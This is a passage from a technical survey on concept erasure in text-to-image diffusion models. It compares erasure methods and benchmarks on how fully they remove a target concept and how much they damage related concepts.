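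They then erased one concept at a time by redirecting it to an empty prompt, and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 classes. For an erased concept $e$ and a tested concept $j$, the damage is

$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j)$$

where $G_0(j)$ is the share of pictures of $j$ in which the classifier has $j$ among its top five guesses before the edit, and $G_e(j)$ is the share after it. Each erased concept yields one row of such differences, and the rows together form a map.

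In the map, erasing a concept leaves most others nearly unchanged. Erasing the English springer removed it completely and clearly damaged the other dogs, while most of the vehicles and instruments stayed as they were. EMMA's gap between similar and random objects fits this pattern. Erasing one concept can also damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first.

The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes, the small structures that hold church bells. Both got worse whatever Bui and colleagues erased, even when the target was Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity. The unedited model was already bad at generating them, with a detection rate of roughly 60% to 80%, compared with nearly 100% for most other classes. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile classes were bell cotes and projectors.

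A ceiling effect in the measure may explain part of this. A school bus can become harder to recognize and still stay among the classifier's top five guesses, whereas an oboe that the model could barely draw before erasure has no such margin. If so, erasure may mildly damage all concepts, with the damage showing up only where the model was already weak. Locality also seems to depend on how much a developer erases. In the experiment with ten dissimilar classes, Ablating Concepts removed five at once, and the top-five detection rate for the other five fell from 97.6% to 66.5%.

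The choice of substitute also changes the amount of damage. Bui and colleagues compared seven substitutes for each anchor, and the damage stayed local with all of them. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as the empty prompt. A close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the springer, did the least harm among the substitutes that still erased the target. Synonyms did even less harm but hardly erased the target.

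### Choosing test neighbors in advance

If damage is mostly local, testing a few well-chosen neighbors can reveal more of it than testing thousands of everyday captions. But the neighbors have to be chosen before anyone knows what the edit will damage. Language models, CLIP and classifier errors produce different lists, and the banana would probably appear on only one of them, so a careful test would draw on all three. The map is asymmetric, so the effect of erasing springers does not predict the effect of erasing setters, and each target would need its own list.

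Concepts that a generator draws poorly need separate treatment. Amara and colleagues excluded concepts that generators consistently failed to draw, which is sensible if the aim is to measure damage from resemblance. But this also excludes the concepts most likely to reveal mild general damage, and controls that start at 100%, like their houses and balloons, are unlikely to reveal it either. A test could instead include a few weakly drawn controls and compare each with its own baseline. If oboes then get worse after a horse is erased, the cause may be general damage rather than the model confusing oboes with horses.

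Publishing the test neighbors creates another problem, because many methods accept a list of concepts to preserve, and a developer can put the test neighbors on it. Amara and colleagues tried this when erasing "cat", adding relatives such as the tiger and the panther one by one. Images of the relatives improved, though not to their original quality, and cats gradually reappeared. They show this in sample pictures but give no rates. Even so, a good score on protected neighbors is weak evidence of how well a method spares unlisted ones, so it would make sense to keep some of the test neighbors secret.

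### Neighbors and parent classes in GRACE

*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps FID but computes it separately for different groups of prompts. "Benign FID" covers everyday COCO captions, "Near-Neighbor FID" covers related concepts, and "Superclass FID" covers the parent class. Each compares the edited model's pictures with the unedited model's, so any change counts against the method. The paper introduces these measures to evaluate its own erasure method, also called GRACE, which adds small trained layers to the network and activates them more strongly when features of the target appear.

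After the erasure of the cartoon dog Snoopy, the scores for three other characters and for everyday captions were as follows:

| Method | Winnie-the-Pooh | Hello Kitty | Pikachu | Everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 25.2 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| SPEED | 26.0 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 20.5 |
| SPM | 26.6 | 22.0 | 32.4 | 19.5 |
| ESD | 37.1 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| Co-Erasing | 34.9 | 49.1 | 77.8 | 24.6 |
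| MACE | 58.4 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 27.7 |

MACE is only about two points worse than ESD on everyday captions, but its FID is roughly three times ESD's on Hello Kitty and Pikachu. SPM matches GRACE on everyday captions but changes Pikachu considerably more than GRACE does.

These numbers are useful only for comparing methods within the study. Moon and colleagues also measured FID against the unedited model and got 4.6 for MACE and 4.5 for ESD on COCO captions, far below the 27.7 and 25.5 here. Differences in the number of images may explain part of the gap, since FID tends to be higher with fewer images. Gong and colleagues also report no FID for the unedited model. A second batch of images from that model would not score exactly zero, so it is unclear how much of GRACE's 19.7 for Pikachu reflects any change in the model.

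FID and CLIP score can also conflict on whether an erasure spared a neighboring concept. After SPM erased Van Gogh, the CLIP score for Monet was 28.48, almost the same as the unedited model's 28.52, which suggests that Monet was unaffected. But the FID was 62.1, twice GRACE's 30.7, which suggests that the Monet images changed considerably. They may have changed in subject or composition while still looking like Monets, but these two scores are not enough to confirm that.

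Gong and colleagues use dogs as the parent class for Snoopy, bears for Winnie-the-Pooh and cats for Hello Kitty. GRACE has an FID of 24.5 for dogs, compared with 35.2 for ESD and 75.4 for MACE, and the results for bears and cats are similar. Gong and colleagues attribute the dog figure to erasing Snoopy, but the CLIP scores listed beside these results are identical to those of models with all three characters erased at once. Some of the damage to dogs therefore probably comes from erasing Winnie-the-Pooh and Hello Kitty.

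## Where a concept ends: subtypes, parent classes, associations and combinations

Few people would object if a model still drew dogs after Snoopy was erased from it. For many other targets, researchers disagree about which related concepts should be erased too. Generality and specificity both depend on where the concept's boundary is drawn, because the boundary determines whether a picture the model still draws counts as leakage and whether one it can no longer draw counts as collateral loss.

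### One edited model under two rules

Wang and colleagues expect a model to keep drawing mares, foals and ponies after "horse" has been erased. They also count puppies and labradors as neighbors of "dog", kittens as neighbors of "cat", and grizzlies and pandas as neighbors of "bear". They picked these neighbors by how close the concepts lie in the network's activations, but closeness alone cannot distinguish a kind of horse, such as a mare, from a related animal, such as a donkey.

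Other researchers treat some of the same words as at least partly inside the erased concept. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose what an erased concept should turn into, and classes "kitten" and "house cat" as terms that overlap with the target. *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that deletes words from the prompt. In its example for "bear", the deleted words include "grizzly" and "panda".

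Suppose a model draws every animal in the table below without fail, and two developers each erase "horse" from a copy of it.

| Pictures that show the animal named in the prompt | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2% | 2% |
| Mare | 10% | 90% |
| Foal | 10% | 90% |
| Pony | 20% | 90% |
| Donkey | 80% | 90% |
| Zebra | 90% | 95% |

If mares, foals and ponies belong to the target, edit A does well. It still produces a horse for 13% of the prompts for them and preserves 85% of the target's neighbors, the donkey and the zebra. If all five animals are neighbors, as Wang and colleagues would classify them, edit A preserves only 42% of them and looks destructive. Edit B preserves 91% of the five, but it fails for someone who wants no horses, because 90% of the prompts for mares, foals and ponies still produce one.

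Whether a subtype counts as part of the target or as a neighbor also affects how entangled the target seems to be. Wang and colleagues estimate that 81% of the activations belonging to "horse" lie close to those of some neighbor, and 78% do when "mare" is the only neighbor. Anyone who counts mares as horses would have to repeat the estimate without "mare" as a neighbor, and it might come out lower.

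Some tests treat a parent class as a synonym for the erased concept but require other members of that class to survive. In the CIFAR-10 test of Lu and colleagues, "vehicle" is a synonym for automobile, so a prompt for a vehicle must not produce an automobile, yet trucks must survive. Zhang and colleagues treat "feline" as a synonym for cat and "canine" as a synonym for dog, while lions, tigers and wolves must stay. These requirements are consistent as long as the concept's boundary is drawn between images rather than words, though they look even more contradictory at first. Both tests use a classifier that scores only the image, so a model prompted with "feline" passes if it generates a tiger and fails if it generates a house cat.

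That solution doesn't work for subtypes, because every picture of a mare is also a picture of a horse. The test designer has to decide how to treat subtypes.

### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree to decide where a concept ends. Its Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) has 11 parent classes at the top, such as vehicle, animal and furniture, then 79 everyday objects from COCO, then versions of each object in three sizes, three colors and three materials. A car can be a "red car", a "small red car" or a "small red wooden car". Each object has 9 versions with one attribute, 27 with two and 27 with three. Including the object's plain name, there are 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all.

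When a developer erases a concept from a model, the model must also lose every concept below it in the hierarchy of concepts, but keep all others. A model with "car" erased must not draw a red car but should still draw a bus. A model with "red car" erased must not draw a small red car but should still draw blue cars and red buses.

Saha and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. One of them, RECE, is a closed-form method that searches for text vectors that bring the target back and removes those too. The table shows the results as measured with CLIP.

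| Method | Target and its versions still drawn | Everything else still drawn | Vehicles still drawn after erasing "vehicle" | Target's attribute found on another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 94.2% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 95.4% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 91.6% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 94.8% | 61.1% |
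| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 94.0% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 93.2% | 60.0% |

The first column of results mostly reflects prompts with attributes. After "cup" was erased, for instance, the plain name produced a cup in only 8% to 10% of images with the four methods listed. The target returns more often as the prompt adds more attributes. In one set of sample pictures, all the methods shown suppress "a bird" but still draw a red bird when asked for one. This failure is surprisingly basic, because every one of these prompts contains the target's name and the trivial eraser that looks for the word would have caught them all.

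The averages also hide large differences between objects. RECE has the lowest average, but when the target is a teddy bear, CLIP still detects one in 73% of images, compared with 35% for UCE. The unedited model draws forks, beds and toasters in only 37% to 38% of images, which partly explains why they seem easy to erase. After UCE, 9.5% of the images for "fork" still show one, which is a quarter of the original rate, compared with a little over a third for cars.

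The losses outside the erased branch are much larger in SEE than in EMMA, although Wei and colleagues used the same 79 objects and base model. UCE kept even similar objects in 86% of images in EMMA, but it keeps only 66.9% of everything outside the branch in SEE. Perhaps the attributes make the prompts more fragile after an edit, since the unedited model handles them well. Saha and colleagues also scored the images with three other image models, whose results are within three points of CLIP's on these two columns, so CLIP alone probably doesn't explain the larger losses.

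Erasing a parent class usually has little effect on its subtypes. After "vehicle" is erased, the model still draws cars, buses and bicycles in more than 90% of images with every method. For seven of the eleven parent classes, subtypes still appear in at least 80% of images with every method. Saha and colleagues count eight in their text, but in their table some methods fall slightly below 80% for electronics and for accessories. The likely reason, suggested by the basic objective, is that the edit changes the model's response to the word "vehicle", but "car" has its own text vector.

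Two parent classes lose much more. Erasing "kitchen" cuts the share of images in which that class's objects appear from 94.5% to between 59% and 66%, and erasing "indoor" cuts it from 86% to between 57% and 62%. By the ordinary meaning of the words, these drops are collateral loss, because "kitchen" and "indoor" are labels under which the makers of COCO grouped objects. A fork is not a kind of kitchen, and a developer who removed kitchens would have no reason to want forks gone. Saha and colleagues count a lower number as better erasure, so the largest collateral losses in this part of the benchmark receive its best scores.

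Since erasing one name leaves so many versions behind, Saha and colleagues also tried to erase all 63 versions of an object. After a single edit for all of them, the models still generated couches and teddy bears. Erasing the versions one after another worked better. In the sample pictures, none of the models generated a teddy bear, although those edited with RECE and MACE still generated something like a couch.

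The experiment compares the two procedures only by how much of the target is left. Sixty-three edits in a row could do considerable damage to other objects, and without a measure of that damage, nobody can tell whether the one-by-one procedure is more precise or merely more destructive. The experiment also concerns colors, sizes and materials, so it does not show that a developer could remove vehicles by erasing cars, then buses, then trains. That approach would also miss every vehicle left off the list.

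### The rest of the scene

Most prompts mention more than one thing. If a prompt asks for a wooden bench and a bird, a model from which benches have been erased should leave out the bench and draw the bird as it would have before the erasure. In an example from Saha and colleagues, the bench disappears, but the bird is made of wood.

Attribute leakage occurs when an attribute meant for the target appears on another object, which is different from leakage of the target itself. Researchers measured it with prompts that give the target an attribute and name a second object without one, then checked whether the second object had acquired the attribute. The unedited model makes this mistake in 35% of cases. Editing raises that rate by 17 to 26 percentage points, with UCE adding the least and SPM the most.

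The network's attention maps, which show where in the image each word has an effect, suggest how this happens. In the unedited model, "wooden" affects the bench. After the erasure there is no bench, and "wooden" affects the bird instead.

Saha and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between erasing a concept effectively and avoiding attribute leakage, but their comparison of methods does not support this. All six methods have more attribute leakage than the unedited model. However, RECE removes the target most thoroughly in this test and has the second-lowest leakage, while SPM removes it least and has the highest.

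Part of the effect may also come from the judges. Size is the attribute that moves most often, and it is relative. A donut looks small beside a couch. If the couch disappears and the donut fills the picture, a classifier may well label it large even though the donut itself hasn't changed. Color and material are therefore safer evidence than size.

A more direct measure would score the target and its surroundings separately in the same picture. Zhang and colleagues do this on a small scale. They erase "corgi" with different substitutes and compute how far the CLIP score falls for the corgi and how much it changes for the rest of the scene. Substitutes that fit naturally into the original sentence removed the corgi more completely and left more of the scene intact.

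### When only the combination is unwanted

Sometimes each part of a scene is harmless and only the combination is a problem. Black Forest Labs, for example, wants to prevent nonconsensual intimate images of real people. A developer may accept portraits of a politician and nudes in the style of a classical painting, but still want to block nude images of the politician. Erasing either the politician or nudity would prevent those images, but it would also remove far more than necessary.

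The tree in SEE contains mild versions of this case, because "blue couch" can be a target. Erasing it should leave couches in other colors and other blue objects intact, but it often doesn't in the sample pictures from Saha and colleagues. All the methods shown fail to draw a blue chair after erasing "blue couch", and a green handbag after erasing "green broccoli". They also struggle with a red clock after erasing "large bed". The clock shares neither word with that target, so some of these failures may reflect general damage to the model. The pictures are selected, and Saha and colleagues do not give separate rates for combinations.

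Such failures are easy to understand from the basic objective, which requires the edited model to treat "blue couch" like a neutral prompt. A model can meet that requirement by becoming worse at depicting blue, couches or both, and the formula does not favor edits that preserve each part. A fair test would therefore need prompts that name the combination, describe it in other words, use each part alone, and pair each part with something else.

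### Must an airport change when airplanes go?

A prompt for an airport may not mention an airplane, but the generator will probably draw one. If the target is "airplane", full generality requires the generator to leave the airplane out, while specificity requires the rest of the picture, including the terminal and the runway, to stay the same.

Existing scores capture this only partly. Wang and colleagues count how often CLIP's best label for a picture from an indirect prompt is the target. A model that produces gray noise for "a jockey at the racetrack" would pass. Fuchi and Takagi compare the output with the original picture, which would expose the noise. But every original in their test contains the target, so even a perfect edit loses some points for removing it.

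Associations can also make a target hard to test. Wei and colleagues excluded the class "person" from their set of objects, partly because generated pictures of things like backpacks often include people.

It is sometimes unclear whether a prompt asks for the target concept or only for something associated with it. Zhang and colleagues erased "blood" and found that the model could still produce bloodstains, or patterns that looked like red stains, from prompts with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain". They treat this as the concept returning through its context. But almost anyone would read a red stain next to a wound as blood, so these words come close to describing the target. A workable test is whether any picture could satisfy the prompt without showing the target. An airport can be shown without airplanes, and a jockey without a horse, so in those cases the developer can require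 the model to omit the target and keep the rest of the scene. If no such picture exists, the prompt is a request for the target, and the edited model has to leave it unfulfilled.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to predict which targets are likely to return like this. They gave a language model sentences with a missing word and compared the probability it assigned to the target's name in typical contexts and in neutral ones. Concepts with a larger difference generally reappeared more often in the pictures. The method doesn't require generating images, so a developer could use it to decide which erasures to test most thoroughly.

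### Three ways to fix the line

Word meaning is the simplest basis for deciding where a concept ends. A dictionary, or a tree like the one in SEE, sets the boundary before anyone edits the model, and outsiders can check it. This basis is also logical, since a model that still draws red cars has not stopped drawing cars. But Wei and colleagues point out that SEE's approach is limited to domains with a ready-made hierarchy, such as everyday objects. A face or a painter's style has no dictionary entry with subtypes below it. Trees can also separate things that look alike. In SEE's tree, for example, the teddy bear is an indoor object with no connection to the bear.

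A line based on visual likeness avoids that problem. If nobody can tell the mule in a generated picture from a horse, it hardly matters that the prompt said "mule". But likeness comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Wang and colleagues measure likeness in the network's activations. When they varied the cutoff over a wide range, the number of neighbors rose from 3 to 9 for "horse" and from 1 to 9 for "castle". Their estimates of overlap hardly changed, but an average of preservation over three neighbors is a different measure from an average over nine. Identifying the neighbors also doesn't settle what to do with them. Wang and colleagues want to protect them, but someone who fears evasion could use the same list to decide what else to erase.

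The third possibility is to start from the reason for the erasure. Wei and colleagues connect the domains in EMMA with privacy, copyright and safety, and these lead to different lines:

- To protect a person's privacy, a developer has to remove that person's recognizable face under any description, but a stranger who looks similar has the same right to appear as anyone else.
- To respect a copyright, the developer has to remove Snoopy in every pose and color, and can leave beagles alone.
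- To keep out dangerous content, it may be sensible to remove borderline cases as well, because a missed case does more harm than a lost neighbor.

Only this approach provides a way to tell which mistakes are worse, and it seems the best one for an actual product. It has two weaknesses. People can agree on a purpose and still disagree about what it covers, and if they don't settle that question, the choice of measuring tool settles it by default. When Zhang and colleagues erased "nudity, sexual", they counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector. They found 647 in images from the unedited model, of which 311 were armpits, bellies or feet. A developer who wants to block pornography does not need to remove bare feet. Using the same erasure method, SPEED, the count fell to 75 when the substitute concept was "a person wearing clothes" and to 15 when it was a gardener in overalls and long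 sleeves. Armpits, bellies and feet accounted for 27 of that further drop of 60.

The other weakness is that most of the evidence concerns horses, cats and cars, which nobody has a particular reason to erase. Without a reason, there is no basis for deciding whether a model that has erased "horse" should still be able to generate a mare. Researchers could at least report results for subtypes separately, so that readers with a specific purpose can count each subtype as something to erase or something to preserve.

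### Letting software draw the line

SELECT and GrOCE both decide automatically where a concept ends, but in quite different ways. SELECT, from Zhang and colleagues, looks for what they call sibling exclusive concepts. A sibling shares the target's parent class and is about equally specific, but nothing can belong to both. For example, if the target is "cat", "dog" is a sibling. Synonyms, parent classes and subtypes do not qualify, so SELECT never puts "kitten" on the list of concepts to protect.

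A language model first proposes siblings. The program then removes those that call up the same associations as the target. For a candidate $a$ and a target $c$, it calculates

$$U(a,c)=\frac{S(a,c)}{S(c,c)}$$

where $S(a,c)$ is the average probability that a second language model gives to words associated with $c$ in sentences about $a$, and $S(c,c)$ is the same average in sentences about $c$ itself. A low ratio is better, because a substitute that suggests the same things as the target may help to bring it back. Among the remaining candidates, the program prefers those that fit into the target's place in a sentence:

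$$\mathrm{CoS}(a,c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(p^{a})}$$

Here $P$ is a set of prompts that name the target, $p^a$ is the prompt $p$ with $a$ in place of the target, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The candidate with the highest score becomes the substitute, and the next few become concepts to preserve. An existing erasure method then makes the edit. For "cat", the substitute was "dog", and the protected neighbors were "raccoon", "lion", "tiger", "bear" and "wolf".

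Zhang and colleagues tried this with SPEED, a closed-form method, on nine targets. With "ground" as a fixed substitute, the target still appeared in 36% of images when the prompt named it and in 44% when the prompt used a synonym. With SELECT, it appeared in 0.5% and 8%. Accuracy on close neighbors was nearly the same, at 91.6% with the fixed substitute and 92.5% with SELECT. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the target more reliably. The list of protected neighbors made little visible difference, even though the edits with fixed substitutes protected only random concepts.

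A sibling can also be the wrong substitute. The program replaced Spider-Man with Batman, which would not help a company that wants to avoid drawing other people's characters. When a developer erases many concepts at once, the siblings of one target may also be targets. In their tests with large numbers of celebrities and artists, Zhang and colleagues protected 100 names chosen beforehand instead of using the automatic lists.

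GrOCE, from Han and colleagues, draws the line between words and leaves the image generator's weights unchanged. It builds a network of words from the text encoder's vocabulary and links two words when their vectors are similar enough. Starting from the target, it considers only words at most two links away and calculates a score for each:

$$s=\exp(-\varphi L)\,y$$

The vector $y$ has a 1 for the target and a 0 for every other word, the matrix $L$ describes the links between words, and $\varphi$ sets how far the influence spreads. The calculation resembles heat spreading from one point, so a word scores high if it has strong or numerous connections to the target. The eight highest-scoring words form a cluster with the target. The program then deletes the prompt words most closely tied to this cluster and passes the rest to the generator.

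After the erasure of Snoopy, Han and colleagues report an FID of exactly 0 for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu, measured against the unedited model. No other method they tested comes close. The zero follows from the design, because the generator produces the same picture as before if the program deletes nothing from the prompt. In this respect GrOCE is a refined version of the trivial eraser that checks for a single name, except that it uses an automatically generated list. The list is essential, since the FID for concepts that should have survived rose to 427 when Han and colleagues left out the step that selects the cluster.

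The zeros also don't measure the effect on concepts inside the cluster. Han and colleagues criticize other methods for still producing grizzlies and polar bears after "bear" is erased, so they want these animals erased too, and their own example also removes the panda. Wang and colleagues would count the loss of the grizzly and the panda as damage. The cluster is the same size for every target, although a corgi has few other names and "vehicle" covers far more than eight kinds of thing. A prompt such as "a jockey at the racetrack" reaches the generator unchanged unless "jockey" or "racetrack" is tied closely enough to the cluster for "horse".

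## How methods widen or narrow an erasure

GrOCE changes only the prompt, whereas most other methods edit weights used for every prompt. The effects of these weight edits depend heavily on their breadth, meaning the range of prompts or internal states they alter. A broader edit stops more indirect prompts from producing the target, but it is also more likely to change neighboring concepts.

### An example in three dimensions

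A cross-attention matrix $W$, which can be either $W_K$ or $W_V$, turns a text vector $c$ into a key or a value, $Wc$. Suppose a developer replaces it with

$$W'=W(I-P)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ is the projection onto the directions spanned by the wordings that the erasure has to cover. The product $Pc$ is the part of $c$ that lies along those directions, and $(I-P)c$ is what remains. The edited layer computes its keys and values from the remainder alone. If the developer covers a single wording with the unit vector $u$, then $P=uu^T$, and any other unit vector loses a part as long as the cosine of its angle with $u$.

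Take an invented text encoder with only three dimensions, in which every phrase has a vector of length one, apart from rounding:

- "horse" is (1, 0, 0)
- a synonym is (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- a description of a horse is (0.3, 0.2, 0.93)
- "donkey" is (0.7, 0.3, 0.65)

The table shows how much of each vector's length the edit removes.

| Wordings covered | "Horse" | Synonym | Description | "Donkey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
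| "Horse" | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "Horse" and the synonym | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Erasing only the name "horse" removes more of "donkey" than of the synonym, so a narrow edit can both miss a synonym and damage a related concept. Erasing the synonym as well removes little more of "donkey", whose component in the new direction is only 0.3. Adding the description removes "donkey" completely, because its vector is about 0.37 times "horse" plus 0.20 times the synonym plus 0.70 times the description, and any linear edit that maps those three to zero also maps "donkey" to zero. The three wordings span the whole space, so the vector for "cactus" would disappear too.

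Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so the loss grows much more slowly. Erasing three wordings would remove a component about $\sqrt{3/768}$, or 6%, as long as a typical unrelated vector. Neighbors lose more because they share directions with the target, and each further wording either increases this loss or leaves it unchanged. The length of the removed component doesn't by itself predict how bad the picture will look, since the softmax and the later layers can dampen or amplify the change.

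### Protecting neighbors within the same edit

Developers can add a list of concepts to preserve. In the notation of Moon and colleagues, slightly adapted, UCE solves

$$\min_{W'}\sum_{c_i\in E}\|W'c_i-v_i^*\|_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in R}\|W'c_j-Wc_j\|_2^2$$

where $E$ contains the wordings to erase, $v_i^*$ is the old key or value of the substitute, and $R$ contains the concepts to preserve. The solution is a compromise between the two sums. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, show that the error on the preserved concepts has a lower limit above zero, and that these errors accumulate as a developer erases more targets.

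SPEED allows changes only in the null space of the preserved concepts, the directions in which none of them has a component. The keys and values of these listed concepts therefore stay exactly as they were. In the example, protecting "donkey" leaves a plane for the edit. The edit can act only on the part of "horse" in that plane, which has a length of 0.71, so it has to be about 1.4 times as strong as an unrestricted edit. If the protected concept had a cosine of 0.95 with "horse", the edit would have to be 3.2 times as strong. The stronger edit can also change any unlisted concept with a component in the directions left open to it.

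The room for editing also shrinks as the list grows. If the text vectors have $d$ dimensions and the preserved vectors form the columns of a matrix $C_0$, then

$$\dim(\text{null space})=d-\mathrm{rank}(C_0C_0^T)$$

In the example, preserving three independent neighbors would leave no room for the erasure. Li and colleagues found that an earlier null-space method gets around this by including directions in which the preserved concepts have a small component, which damages those concepts again. SPEED instead shortens the list of concepts to preserve. It calculates how far the erasure alone would shift each concept, keeps only those with an above-average shift, and then adds variations of them.

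Several other methods use the same principle. *HOSE* (2026) restricts weight updates to directions orthogonal to the preserved concepts, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator that leaves the space of the preserved concepts unchanged. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the principle to fine-tuning by removing the components of each update that would disturb nearby concepts. This preserved concepts in the target's own domain best, but when the target was an object, concepts from the other domain survived slightly less well than with two competing approaches.

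### Listing more wordings

The most direct way to broaden an edit is to add synonyms and descriptions to $E$. This covers the listed phrases and, to some extent, phrases with similar vectors, but misses contexts and descriptions that nobody thought of. According to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, paraphrases consistently get past edits built from a few short prompts naming the target.

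Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested longer lists in a later version of that work, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. They erased Pikachu using 6 to 50 natural prompts and checked how well the model could still generate nine other cartoon characters. When they derived the edit from text vectors, longer lists suppressed Pikachu more strongly but also damaged the other characters more, as in the three-dimensional example.

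### RealEra: random points around the target

Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *RealEra*, broaden the erasure without a list of words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction and a random distance up to a set radius, and shift the target's text vector by that amount.
2. Keep the shifted vector only if its cosine with the original lies within a set range.
3. Redirect the original and the shifted vectors to a substitute, whose vector also varies slightly. Liu and colleagues found that sending many vectors to a single point damaged the model.
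4. Choose further random vectors beyond the radius and hold the model's response to them constant. They call this step beyond-concept regularization.

The method first applies these requirements to $W_K$ and $W_V$ with a closed-form edit, then to the noise predictions by fine-tuning small added matrices. To measure what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues erased "automobile" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures show how often CLIP recognized the class in question.

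| Version | Automobile, by name | Automobile, by synonym | Nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 95.8% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Without shifted vectors | 3.4% | 22.2% | 98.9% |
| With shifted vectors | 1.9% | 3.2% | 88.2% |
| With shifted vectors and regularization | 1.9% | 4.8% | 97.5% |

The shifted vectors reduced leakage through synonyms by 19 percentage points but lowered the score on the other classes by almost 11. Regularization restored more than nine of those 11 points and increased leakage by less than two. This is much better than the simple projection would suggest, though "automobile" is a favorable case. Over all ten classes of CIFAR-10, RealEra leaked slightly less than MACE on synonyms (8.4% against 10.5%) and preserved the other classes slightly less well (95.9% against 97.4%). Liu and colleagues give two figures for the unedited model on synonyms of "automobile",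 92.7% in this experiment and 75.9% in their main comparison, and don't explain the difference.

The test provides little evidence about neighbors inside the radius, because only one of the nine other classes, trucks, closely resembles automobiles. In the three-dimensional example, "donkey" lies 0.78 from "horse" and the synonym lies 0.89 away, so every sphere around "horse" that includes the synonym also includes "donkey", which regularization outside the sphere cannot protect.

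The shifted vectors also probably don't correspond to related concepts, although Liu and colleagues assume they do. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random step from "automobile" will almost never lead toward an actual word. Li and colleagues object to random shifts of preserved concepts for the similar reason that many of the resulting vectors yield no coherent picture. Perhaps the shifts help mainly by preventing the edit from fitting one exact vector.

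Adjusting the settings does not solve the problem. A larger radius improves erasure but harms other concepts, while using more points outside the radius protects other concepts but weakens the erasure of synonyms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how to define an associated concept.

### Removing a subspace

*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) edits the weights in much the same way as the projection example. It collects the text vectors of several prompts for the target and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions they share. It then gives these directions different weights and removes them from the cross-attention matrices. The edit covers every mixture of the collected wordings, including mixtures that aren't in any of the prompts, but it doesn't cover wordings whose vectors point in other directions.

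Moon, Jun and colleagues suspected that many wordings of a request point in different directions from prompts that name the target. They took six short prompts naming each target and derived the main directions twice, once from the text vectors and once from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of directions and tested it on held-out natural prompts. The classifier using text vectors recognized 12% of the prompts as requests for the target, while the one using six vectors of layer outputs recognized 64%.

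Their method, CASE, therefore removes directions from the layer outputs. It runs the prompts from ten different starting noises for ten denoising steps each, averages each layer's output over the image, and calculates a projection $P_F$ for the target. A second projection, $P_R$, covers the concepts to preserve. CASE combines the two into

$$M=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

and replaces each $W$ with $MW$. The operator leaves everything in the preserved space unchanged, but it may leave some of the target as well. Applied to the example, with "horse" as the target and "donkey" protected, it keeps "donkey" intact and leaves 0.49 of "horse", which is the square of the cosine between the two. If the cosine were 0.95, 0.90 of "horse" would survive.

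The experiments with Pikachu follow this pattern. Without a list of characters to preserve, the edit suppressed Pikachu almost completely but badly damaged the nine other characters. Moon, Jun and colleagues write that it removed "a broad semantic direction instead of only the intended concept". As they lengthened the list, Pikachu reappeared quickly under the edit based on text vectors and slowly under the one based on layer outputs.

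Averaged over categories, the target appeared in 39% of images when CASE used text vectors and in 14% when it used layer outputs. Other concepts from the same category survived at about 61% in both cases. Broader coverage therefore did almost no extra harm to related concepts, which the three-dimensional example does not predict. This is probably because different wordings that lead to the same picture produce similar states inside the network, even if their text vectors have little in common. In the example, this would mean moving the synonym and the description closer to "horse" while leaving "donkey" where it was.

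A better choice of space can therefore improve both generality and specificity, though there is probably a limit. The overlap that Wang and colleagues found between "horse" and its neighbors is also present in the cross-attention activations. CASE also needs a varied sample of these activations. When it used only one starting noise per prompt, the target appeared in only 9% of images, but survival of the other concepts fell from 61% to 53%.

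### Training against prompts that still work

Receler, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE broaden an erasure in rounds. In each round, a search finds inputs that bring the target back, and the method extends the erasure to cover them. A developer doesn't have to guess which wordings will still produce the target, and the search can find inputs that no person would write.

The edit also covers inputs close to those the search finds, but a different kind of search may still recover the target. This approach tends to produce the broadest edits, because each round adds directions that still carry some of the target, whether or not neighboring concepts use them too. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that DUO and STEREO, two methods designed to withstand such searches, are generally the most robust but preserve other concepts significantly less well.

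### Gates and sparse features

Other methods keep the edit small or apply it only some of the time. Some use a gate, a small added network that estimates how strongly a prompt refers to the target and scales the edit to match. If the gate stays closed, the model runs unmodified. This protects neighboring concepts well, but an indirect prompt that the gate does not recognize can still produce the target.

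SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. During generation, SAeUron switches off the features most typical of the target. If the target is a horse, this can work even on prompts that never name it, provided they activate those features, but the generator may still produce a horse from features that many animals share. Wang and colleagues found that SAeUron preserves related concepts better than aggressive methods do, but that the target can still appear when a prompt describes its context without naming it.

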